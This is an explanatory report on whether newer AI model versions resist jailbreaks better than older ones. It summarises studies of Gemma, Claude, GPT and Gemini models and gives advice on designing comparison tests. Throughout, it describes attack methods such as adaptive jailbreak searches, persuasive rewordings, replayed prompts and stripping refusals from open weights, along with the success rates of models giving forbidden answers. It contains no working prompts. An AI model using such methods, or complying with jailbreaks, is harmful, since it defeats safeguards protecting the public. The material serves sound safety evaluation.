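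Compression also alters a copy. A common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. The rounding slightly changes the model's predictions, which may affect its refusals. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues tested compressed models on a range of measures that included toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models with 4 bits per weight did about as well as the originals, but models with 3 bits did significantly worse. Pruning, which removes weights altogether, also made models significantly worse, even when it removed only half the weights.

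Whether a developer's safety results apply to a compressed model also depends on who compressed it and when. OpenAI compressed most of the weights in its gpt-oss models to 4.25 bits each and carried out the later stages of training, including refusal training, with the compression in place. Its published safety results therefore apply to the compressed models. Anyone else who compresses a model after release needs to test it again.

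With an open-weight model, anyone can go further and remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Rules that change after training

An older version was also trained to follow older rules. The two GPT-4o versions still in OpenAI's API date from August and November 2024, soon after OpenAI published the first Model Spec, which it has revised many times since. In September 2025 it added principles for models that take actions on a user's behalf, and replaced its guidance on refusals with guidance on safe-completions. In October 2025 it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

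In August 2026, OpenAI removed what it called outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models", which answer without first writing out intermediate reasoning. OpenAI was still selling one such model, GPT-4o.

The reorganisation of October 2026 went further, grouping the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI added guidance on using personal context and supporting human oversight, and dropped most of its detailed style instructions. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects (unintended consequences of a model's actions) to a level that users can override. It is exploring new training methods to teach models the five values, but these cannot change weights it has already released.

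These changes make it harder to decide what counts as a gap in an older version. The most dangerous requests are straightforward, because thezvi found the red lines unchanged and the new document similar to the old one overall. If GPT-4o gives instructions for a weapon capable of mass casualties, it breaks the 2026 rules as well as the earlier ones. But if it handles a conversation with a teenager in a way that only the December 2025 principles forbid, it breaks a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. The user may be just as badly served in either case, but the first problem comes from the training and the second from keeping an old model in service.

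The mismatch can also make an older version too strict. A model trained to refuse outright may turn down a question that it should answer in general terms under the current rules.

### How long old versions stay available

Developers publish retirement dates for their models. The table shows how long four models stayed available through their developers' APIs after a successor arrived. The dates come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and, for Gemini 2.0 Flash's end date, AI Tools History Archive's *Google Gemini 2.0 Flash models*.

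| Older model | Successor and its date | API shutdown | Time after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August and November 2024 versions) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 17 months |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini, 7 August 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 14½ months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Claude Haiku 3.5, 22 October 2024 (the date in its name) | 20 April 2026 | 18 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17 June 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 11½ months |

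Two of these models outlast their successors. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5 in February 2026, two months before Haiku 3. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about a month before the GPT-4o versions that GPT-5 replaced. Customers can't assume that the oldest and least protected models will be retired first.

Retirement dates also depend on how customers access a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 13 February 2026, six months after GPT-5 arrived. Business customers could keep using it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, chatbots that customers configure for their own purposes. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. OpenAI may also sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its official shutdown.

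Retirement dates can also change. In March 2026, Google Cloud listed 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, exactly a year after its release. A later record, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, gives Google's shutdown date for the model as 1 December 2026. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but announced GPT-4o's shutdown only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice.

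Businesses have a practical reason to want old versions kept. Suppose a company uses a model to extract totals from invoices and has spent months adjusting its software to the way that model formats its answers. A new model may be better in general and still break the software. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the output, speed and cost before they switch. This testing takes time, and a sudden shutdown would stop products that depend on the old version.

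Some people are also attached to a particular model. VentureBeat reported on a movement of users who fought to preserve GPT-4o. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models about a year after release, but it acknowledges that talking to a particular model matters to many of its users. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers of its app, and to API customers on request, partly because users valued its character.

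Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, but it has committed to preserving their weights and hopes eventually to make past models public again. It lists researchers losing access to models they need for comparative studies as one of the downsides of retirement.

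## Whether newer versions keep the rules better

Developers tell customers of a retiring model to move to a newer one. The newer model usually follows the content rules at least as well when tested with jailbreaks that are already public. When testers write new jailbreaks for each model, the newer one sometimes does worse. A newer version can also improve on one kind of harm while getting worse on another.

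### Evidence of improvement

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. It started from 60 forbidden questions, ten in each of six categories of harm, and counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the question and answered it completely. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, and the trend was clearest within a single family.

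Some jailbreak methods did much worse than their inventors had reported. They reword the question so heavily that the model answers a different one, which looser scoring would still count as a success. Some of the success rates on small models were again low because those models couldn't follow complicated jailbreaks.

All 11 jailbreak methods were public, so a developer could train its next model to refuse them. The newer the model, the more of these methods its developer could have known about before release. Part of the trend may therefore come from training against known jailbreaks. Such training is useful, but it makes the trend weaker evidence that newer models will resist jailbreaks nobody has written yet.

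The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They may use a known one or invent their own. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares their attacks on the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The experts got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. For the second, they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

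AISI did not name the systems or say whether they came from the same developer, so they may not be an old and a new version of one product. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, and Davies, whose team did the work, calls time a rough measure. The newer system was much harder to break, but once the experts had a working jailbreak, it worked about equally well on both systems. AISI adds that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

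AISI's experts sometimes get help that outsiders would not. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models for tests of its biology safeguards. AISI does not say whether the seven-hour system was one of OpenAI's.

AISI promised regular editions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but no second edition had appeared by late November 2026. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do work that took experts hours in 2025, the seven-hour figure may already be too high for the same system.

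OpenAI reports that, on its own jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. It attributes the improvement to new training techniques that make the model itself more robust.

### Investment and intelligence

Newer models are also more capable, but more capable models resist attacks only slightly better on average, which is nowhere near enough to explain a 40-fold difference. Davies recalls that people in the field once expected greater capability to solve much of the problem, since a more capable model might be better at recognising when someone is trying to trick it. AISI checked this using data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a standard test of difficult science questions. Differences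 in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

AISI attributes the improvement mainly to the effort and money that companies spend on safeguards. It cites training methods such as deliberative alignment, filters that monitor conversations live, and programmes for finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to use a language or code that the model understands but a weaker filter does not.

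The clearest support for this explanation comes from a single model. Davies said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's age and intelligence were the same in both cases, but its developer had invested more in protecting against biological misuse. The 30-fold difference is almost as large as the one between AISI's two systems, so the model roughly resembles the stronger system when users ask about biology and the weaker one when they ask about other kinds of harm.

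Biology is also easier to protect than some other subjects. AISI notes that developers can more safely block subjects with few harmless uses, because fewer legitimate users lose out. Even in biology, protection was uneven, and some models answered certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

How well the latest models keep the rules also depends on the developer. Davies said in December 2025 that they took his team from 30 minutes to five hours to break, depending on the company. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. All four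 models were current in July 2026, so knowing that a model was recent would not have helped a buyer predict where it fell in that range.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result may look odd beside the 59% refusal rate in OpenAI's own tests. This is probably because OpenAI had concentrated on the safeguards around the model. It had improved the filters for GPT-5.6, which may stop a jailbreak that gets past the model's trained refusals. OpenAI also says it used more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

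### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models are open-weight, so a tester can run old and new versions side by side without external filters. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations released between 2024 and 2026.

Mitra used a program that generated jailbreaks, scored the answers and built new jailbreaks from the most successful ones. To keep the results varied, the program stored the best prompt for each combination of approach, text encoding and kind of harm. Each run lasted 200 rounds of 50 prompts. The attack success rate is the share of prompts in the final collection that got a harmful answer, as judged by another model. Mitra ran the program three times on each generation and sent each model 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak.

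| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Success rate with jailbreaks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Success rate with plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Jailbreaks: cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Jailbreaks: misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Jailbreaks: chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

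Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 did better than all three earlier generations. Anyone who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 in 2025 probably got a model that was easier to jailbreak.

The evidence for this is limited because each model had only three runs, and the results varied. Gemma 2's success rates ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, while Gemma 3's were all higher, between 32.9% and 35.2%. If the two models were equally vulnerable, chance alone would separate their results this completely 10% of the time (in 2 of the 20 equally likely ways to split six results into two groups of three). Three runs per model cannot give stronger evidence than that, and Mitra claims no statistical significance. However, the plain requests also succeeded most often on Gemma 3 and least often on Gemma 4.

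Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the changes this required may have disrupted its refusal training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the best results, so accepting images does not have to weaken refusals. Google may instead have changed its training data or its refusal training, or the search may have found more to exploit in a more capable model. Mitra did not have the training details needed to choose between these explanations.

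The models' weak subjects also changed between generations, which the overall rates don't show. Cybercrime was the weakest subject for the first three generations but was almost no longer a problem in Gemma 4. Gemma 4 was, however, about seven times as vulnerable to misinformation as Gemma 1. On these figures, a business concerned mainly with misinformation would have done better with the oldest model.

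### Why a replay flatters the newer version

An easier way to compare two versions is to collect prompts that worked on the old one and replay them on the new one. Mitra tried this between every pair of the four generations, in both directions. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the replayed prompts got a harmful answer, far below the rates for jailbreaks that the program developed against each model.

Jailbreaks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for those developed against Gemma 2. A tester who only replayed the Gemma 2 prompts on Gemma 3 would have seen a success rate of no more than 6.7% and wrongly concluded that Gemma 3 was almost three times as safe.

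This happens because the program kept the prompts that did well on the old model and discarded those that did badly. The new model is then tested with prompts selected for the old model's weaknesses, while its own go untested. Replaying prompts in the other direction makes the old model look better for the same reason. Prompts developed against later generations succeeded at most 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, compared with 21.3% for prompts developed against Gemma 1 itself. In practice, people usually have prompts from the old version and want to test the new one, so the bias usually favors the new version.

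The effect was large even for Gemma 4, which really was safer. Replayed jailbreaks succeeded against it 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 12.3% for new ones.

Chang and colleagues found that prompts transferred much better between models of the same size that shared a data recipe and refusal examples, but Gemma's generations differ in size and design. The two studies also measured transfer differently. Chang and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal. By that measure, Mitra's prompts also transferred fairly well, with 44% to 46% of replayed prompts avoiding a refusal on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, though most of the resulting answers were harmless.

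Similarly, the NBC News result is good evidence that GPT-5 resisted the jailbreak that worked on o4-mini, but much weaker evidence that it would resist jailbreaks developed specifically against it.

Replaying old jailbreaks is still useful for checking whether a developer has closed a known gap. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra to make sure they no longer worked, and also ran new automated attacks against it.

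### Three Anthropic models

A study of commercial models found a reversal similar to Gemma 3's, so Gemma 3 may not have been a one-off. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (listed in order of release) through a developer interface.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In the first, an adaptive search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops those that make no progress and develops the rest. In the second, the attacking model rewrites the request only once, to make it more persuasive. Five other models graded the answers, and Franco counted an attack as successful when at least four of them judged the answer harmful.

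| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, counting only replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One rewording, counting only replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was about twice as resistant as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less resistant than both. The success rate of the attack that needed the fewest resources rose from less than 1% on Fable 5 to nearly 8% on Fable 5.1, even though 5.1 is numbered as a minor update.

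The last three rows help explain the differences. Fable 5 returned nothing to almost half of the attempts, and an empty reply cannot be harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, the adaptive search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from its empty replies. These could come from a filter as well as from the model, and Franco does not separate the two. Empty replies do not fully explain the results for the persuasive rewordings, because Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 even on requests that got a reply.

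Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and with a newer attacking model, which weakens the comparison. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look more vulnerable than it is. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised success rates everywhere, but adaptive searches on child-safety requests succeeded 5.5% of the time on Fable 5.1, down from 10.2% on Fable 5. The two attacking models are also similar in size and come from the same family.

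This does not fully answer the objection. The success of a single rewording depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes, while an adaptive search can recover from a weak first attempt. A better writer might therefore improve the results of single rewordings most, and Fable 5.1 did so badly against those. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is also less certain, because it reverses if an answer counts as harmful when only one or two graders say it is.

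As with Gemma, the weak spots shifted from one subject to another between versions. Attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8 but only 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 was the most resistant model overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time. FAR.AI's good result for Fable 5 is compatible with this, because its leaderboard covers only chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

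### GPT-4o and the two versions of GPT-5

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o soon after GPT-5's release. It sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

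CCDH blamed GPT-5's training in safe-completions. It claimed that the new method prevents unsafe answers less effectively than refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The examples fit that explanation. GPT-4o, for instance, refused to write a fictional suicide note, while GPT-5 offered to write one in what it called a safe and creative way. A model that answers more often has more chances to give a bad answer. OpenAI's own tests had also shown that GPT-5 did better on some subjects and worse on others. CCDH counted harmful answers rather than breaches of OpenAI's content rules, so some of the 63 may not have broken those rules.

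OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect improvements it had made to ChatGPT in early October 2025, including an updated GPT-5 model, parental controls and automatic switching to safer models. It also said that CCDH had used the API, which lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. Both points limit what the result can show about ChatGPT after the update, but the result is still relevant to people who used products built on the API.

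The reply also shows that the name "GPT-5" covered more than one model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with the one that replaced it on 3 October, both called GPT-5. The table gives the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policies on some of the company's tests. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, and they do not represent ordinary use.

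| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Non-violent illicit activity | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The October version did better than the August version on all but one of the 13 kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI tested, the exception being extremism. The two largest improvements came on new tests, which OpenAI had built around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version was bound to do poorly on them, much as an old model does on prompts selected because they got it to break the rules. The self-harm instructions test is a fairer guide because it existed before the August version launched. The failure rate on that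 test fell by a little under half.

An independent test that reports a result for "GPT-5" without saying when and how the testers accessed the model could therefore be about either version. OpenAI continues to update models under the same name. In August 2026, it published separate safety results for an updated GPT-5.6. It had tested the model for disallowed content at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those, so these tests did not cover higher settings.

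### How far age predicts failure

A newer version does not reliably keep the rules better than the one before it. Mitra's seven categories of harm and three upgrades give 21 comparisons between a Gemma model and its successor, and attacks succeeded less often on the newer model in 12 of them. In Franco's ten categories, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in nine, but Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 in only one. The newer model therefore did better in 22 of the 41 comparisons, about as often as chance would predict. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, which pushes such counts towards half, but others are large. For example, attacks seeking misinformation succeeded 17% of the time on Gemma 2 and 80% of the time on Gemma 3.

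Over longer periods, a model's age predicts somewhat better how well it keeps the rules. Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 1 in five of the seven categories, and Huang and colleagues found a general decline in rule-breaking across many models. An old model has usually missed several rounds of investment, at least some of which will have worked.

The kind of attack also matters. Franco tried fixed disguises on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as well, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a standard template, and they succeeded no more than 0.17% of the time in almost 47,000 attempts on each model. Developers have evidently learned to stop these well-known tricks, so a model that predates that work is probably more vulnerable to them. The adaptive attacks and persuasive rewordings that reversed the order of the Anthropic models have no fixed pattern for developers to train against. This difference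 probably explains much of the disagreement between JailMeter, which used published methods, and the two studies that found reversals.

A developer's work since an older version came out is therefore a more useful guide than the version's age. o4-mini was only about four months older than GPT-5, but NBC News tested it on weapons instructions, where OpenAI had just strengthened its safeguards. On a subject OpenAI had neglected, the two models' results might have been much closer.

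## Planning a test of a deployed model

In 2025 NBC News tried one jailbreak on five OpenAI models. According to *Incident 1238* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, the jailbreak was already publicly documented, so any user could have tried it. The reporters used it before asking questions the models would normally refuse, on subjects from bank fraud to nuclear weapons.

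| Model | Released | Ways to reach it in October 2025 | Attempts that got a forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | ChatGPT menu, API | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | Download, other companies' servers | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 7 August 2025 | Automatic fallback in ChatGPT, API | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | ChatGPT default, API | 0 of 20 |

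The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, which all declined to answer.

The differences between OpenAI's models are too large to be due to chance, but the test was not designed to explain them. A tester who wants to explain them has to make several choices before sending the first request.

### State the rule

A tester needs a written rule to tell whether a model's answer breaks it. For the NBC News questions, the rule is the Model Spec's ban on detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities. OpenAI's spokesperson instead said that asking for help with mass harm breaks the usage policies, but those apply to the user, not the model. OpenAI revises the Model Spec often, so the tester should save a dated copy of the rule.

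Some tests use a standard other than the developer's own rules. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, asked chatbots in June and August 2026 for material from Russian state media under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That may matter under EU law, but it breaks the developers' rules only if those rules forbid it.

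NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) raises a similar problem. Its reporters got four of five chatbots to list candidates to vote for. In their election policies, Anthropic promises accurate and balanced answers, and OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will not manipulate users. Neither promise clearly rules out listing candidates who share a voter's stated views. SpaceX, which makes Grok, had published no election policy, so Grok's answers could not break one.

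### List the versions people can reach

The default version is the obvious one to test, but which version is the default depends on the account. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described GPT-5.6 Luna as the new default for free users, while eligible paying users were getting GPT-6 Sol. A tester using the default on an eligible paid account would therefore miss Luna, which is also the GPT-5.6 model without the extra biology and cybersecurity checks.

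The automatic fallback can bring versions into a test that the user never chose. Suppose that in October 2025 a tester sent 20 single-message jailbreaks from a free account in one afternoon and recorded them all as tests of GPT-5. The limit was ten messages in five hours, so the last ten would have gone to the mini version. At the rates NBC News found, about five of those would have succeeded, and the tester would have wrongly reported a 25% success rate for GPT-5. The limits also change. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* gave the limit for Plus subscribers in August 2025 as 80 messages every three hours, half what NBC News reported two months later.

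A fallback can also move a user to an older version. In October 2026, a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance was automatically switched to GPT-5.6.

Other versions are available only outside the app. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, but the company plans to keep it in the API until 1 April 2027. Cloud companies that resell the models set their own dates. In mid-2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements* listed one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for retirement that November, almost a year before OpenAI's shutdown date. A full list of available versions therefore needs to cover each type of account, the fallbacks, customised chatbots, the API, other companies' clouds and downloads.

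### Choose the route of access

Results for the same model name can differ between the app and the API. This became an issue in a test that NPR reported in November 2026, in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. One in three of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date, as were one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

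Anthropic replied that the nonprofit had run part of the test through an API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website in a separate internal study and found them comparable.

Anthropic's objection that safeguards may have been inactive is plausible. An app usually has a system prompt and often searches the web, while an API request may have neither unless the tester adds them. Web search especially helps with questions about this year's registration deadline. But Anthropic raised only a possibility, whereas the nonprofit had compared the app with the API. Publishing the counts for each would let readers judge how much the difference mattered.

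A tester could send the same 100 questions through the API and the Claude app on the same day. If Claude gets 33 wrong through the API and 31 wrong in the app, the route hardly matters. If it gets 33 wrong through the API but only 10 in the app, the API result greatly overstates the errors that app users see, though it still applies to products built on the API without those safeguards. The nonprofit was measuring accuracy, but the same comparison works for refusals.

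Testing only in the app would avoid the dispute, but it is slow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* notes that the terms of use forbid extracting data from ChatGPT automatically, so a tester has to type each request by hand. The API is built for automated requests. In 2024, election officials and AI researchers used a custom tool to question five models through their APIs, though AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* cautioned that this was not exactly how people use chatbots. A sensible plan is to run the full test through the API and type a random sample of the same requests into the app. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing applies to both routes, so the tester should ask for permission first.

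The API and ChatGPT routes may not lead to the same weights. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that "GPT-5" in the API is only the reasoning model from the larger system in ChatGPT. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that this presentation makes it unclear what "the model" is. NBC News did not report which route it used for each result, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5's 20 refusals came from the fast model, the reasoning model or both.

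A tester can download and run an open-weight model or pay another company to run it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names more than a dozen companies and tools that offered the models at launch. These hosts can differ in ways that affect the results. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, one host cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000. The shorter limit could end an answer while the model was still reasoning, and in a refusal test such an answer could look harmless. The tester should choose one host, check its token limit and use it throughout.

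### Choose the requests

Each version should get the same requests. NBC News asked OpenAI's models about many subjects, but asked the rival models only about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all announced extra safeguards that year against the misuse of their models for bioweapons. The rivals' refusals are therefore a good sign for some of the best-protected subjects, but they don't show how the same models would have handled requests about bank fraud.

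Weak spots differ by subject, so the requests should cover the subjects the tester cares about. A tester who can't securely store dangerous answers can leave out weapons and test rules where a leaked answer would do little harm. Each forbidden request also needs a harmless one on the same subject, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a forbidden request once may answer it on another attempt. During Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe repeatedly gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same invented voter profiles and sometimes got materially different advice, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*. If a model answers a forbidden request 20% of the time, a tester who tries once has an 80% chance of seeing only a refusal. The chance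 of seeing only refusals falls to 33% with five attempts in separate conversations (0.8⁵) and to 11% with ten.

A test needs a variety of questions, even if each is asked repeatedly, because a model may handle one question unusually well or badly. For its 2026 election test, the think tank ISD collected 400 answers from each of six models, using prompts tailored to ten US states.

The tester should also decide in advance who will read the answers. NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to review ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Batalis found that individual steps often appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work together. This is useful evidence about one model, but the answers from o4-mini and GPT-5-mini may have been better or worse. NBC News also did not explain how it chose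 the ten answers. Ideally, the tester should give the expert a random sample from every version, without revealing which version wrote each answer.

### Choose between plain requests, a fixed jailbreak and an adaptive test

Plain requests show how often a version breaks the rules without a jailbreak. NBC News described its questions as ones that would normally get a refusal, but it did not publish results for the questions without the jailbreak. Small models sometimes answer forbidden questions asked directly, so o4-mini might have answered some of the 93% anyway.

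Giving every version the same jailbreak, word for word, makes the versions easy to compare. The test is also easy to repeat after an update if the tester has recorded which models the jailbreak worked on. *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, reports that one jailbreak strategy drew detailed information on every topic tested from three popular AI platforms between August and December 2025. But its published summary doesn't identify the platforms or versions, so a reader can't use it to compare an old version with a new one.

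In an adaptive test, the tester responds to refusals, as a determined user would. When NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini which candidates to vote for, all five declined at first. The reporters then gave an ordinary reason for wanting a short list, and every chatbot except Gemini supplied the list within two or three prompts. When Reporters Without Borders ran its own test, Gemini and Vibe (from the French company Mistral) resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, while Meta AI kept refusing. A test that stopped at the first answer would have missed these failures.

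The result of an adaptive test depends partly on the tester's persistence. If the tester gives up on GPT-5 after three attempts but tries o4-mini 30 times, o4-mini will look worse even if the two are equally robust. The tester should set a limit in advance, such as five follow-ups per request, and apply it to every version. The tester should also start the search afresh on each version, because replaying prompts found on one version would bias the comparison.

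A test can use all three methods. Trying each of 40 forbidden requests five times plainly and five times with a fixed jailbreak would take 400 conversations per version, and an adaptive test of each request would add 40. The adaptive tests would have been most useful for GPT-5, because NBC News tried only one jailbreak on it. Even for that jailbreak, 20 refusals leave wide uncertainty about how often it works.

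### Add comparison models

To find out whether age makes a model easier to jailbreak, a tester needs models that differ in age but are otherwise as similar as possible. In the NBC News test, only o4-mini was clearly older than GPT-5, and it was also a small model. The gpt-oss models were almost the same age as GPT-5, but they were open-weight. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of age from the effects of size and open weights.

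The results already rule out age as the whole explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on the same day. To separate age from size, the test also needed an older, larger model, such as o3, which OpenAI (2025) had released alongside o4-mini.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3: no result reported | o4-mini: 93% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 0 of 20 | GPT-5-mini: 49% |

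Among the smaller models, the jailbreak succeeded 44 percentage points less often on the newer one. If it had succeeded 90% of the time on o3, the older large model, the difference between old and new would have been even greater among the larger models. If it had succeeded only 5% of the time on o3, size would have mattered more than age, and the old large model would have been much safer than the new small one.

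Even with o3, the comparison would not isolate the effect of age, because OpenAI introduced both safe-completions and new biology filters with the GPT-5 models. Separating the results by subject would help, since the biology filters could not explain an improvement on bank fraud.

Open-weight models need a separate comparison. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse and reason in a similar way to o4-mini, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matches o4-mini on its main reasoning tests. The jailbreak in the NBC News test also succeeded at similar rates on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini. This suggests that the older training method mattered more than the release date, and that any filters OpenAI ran around o4-mini did little to stop this jailbreak. A tester could check the effect of filters by running a downloaded gpt-oss model with and without a filter.

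Comparing the two gpt-oss models could also have shown the effect of size, since they share a release date and much of their training. NBC News combined their results, but the jailbreak failed only seven times in total. If each model got half of the 250 attempts, the jailbreak worked at least 94% of the time on each. A jailbreak that almost always works can't show much difference between models, so a test should also include weaker jailbreaks.

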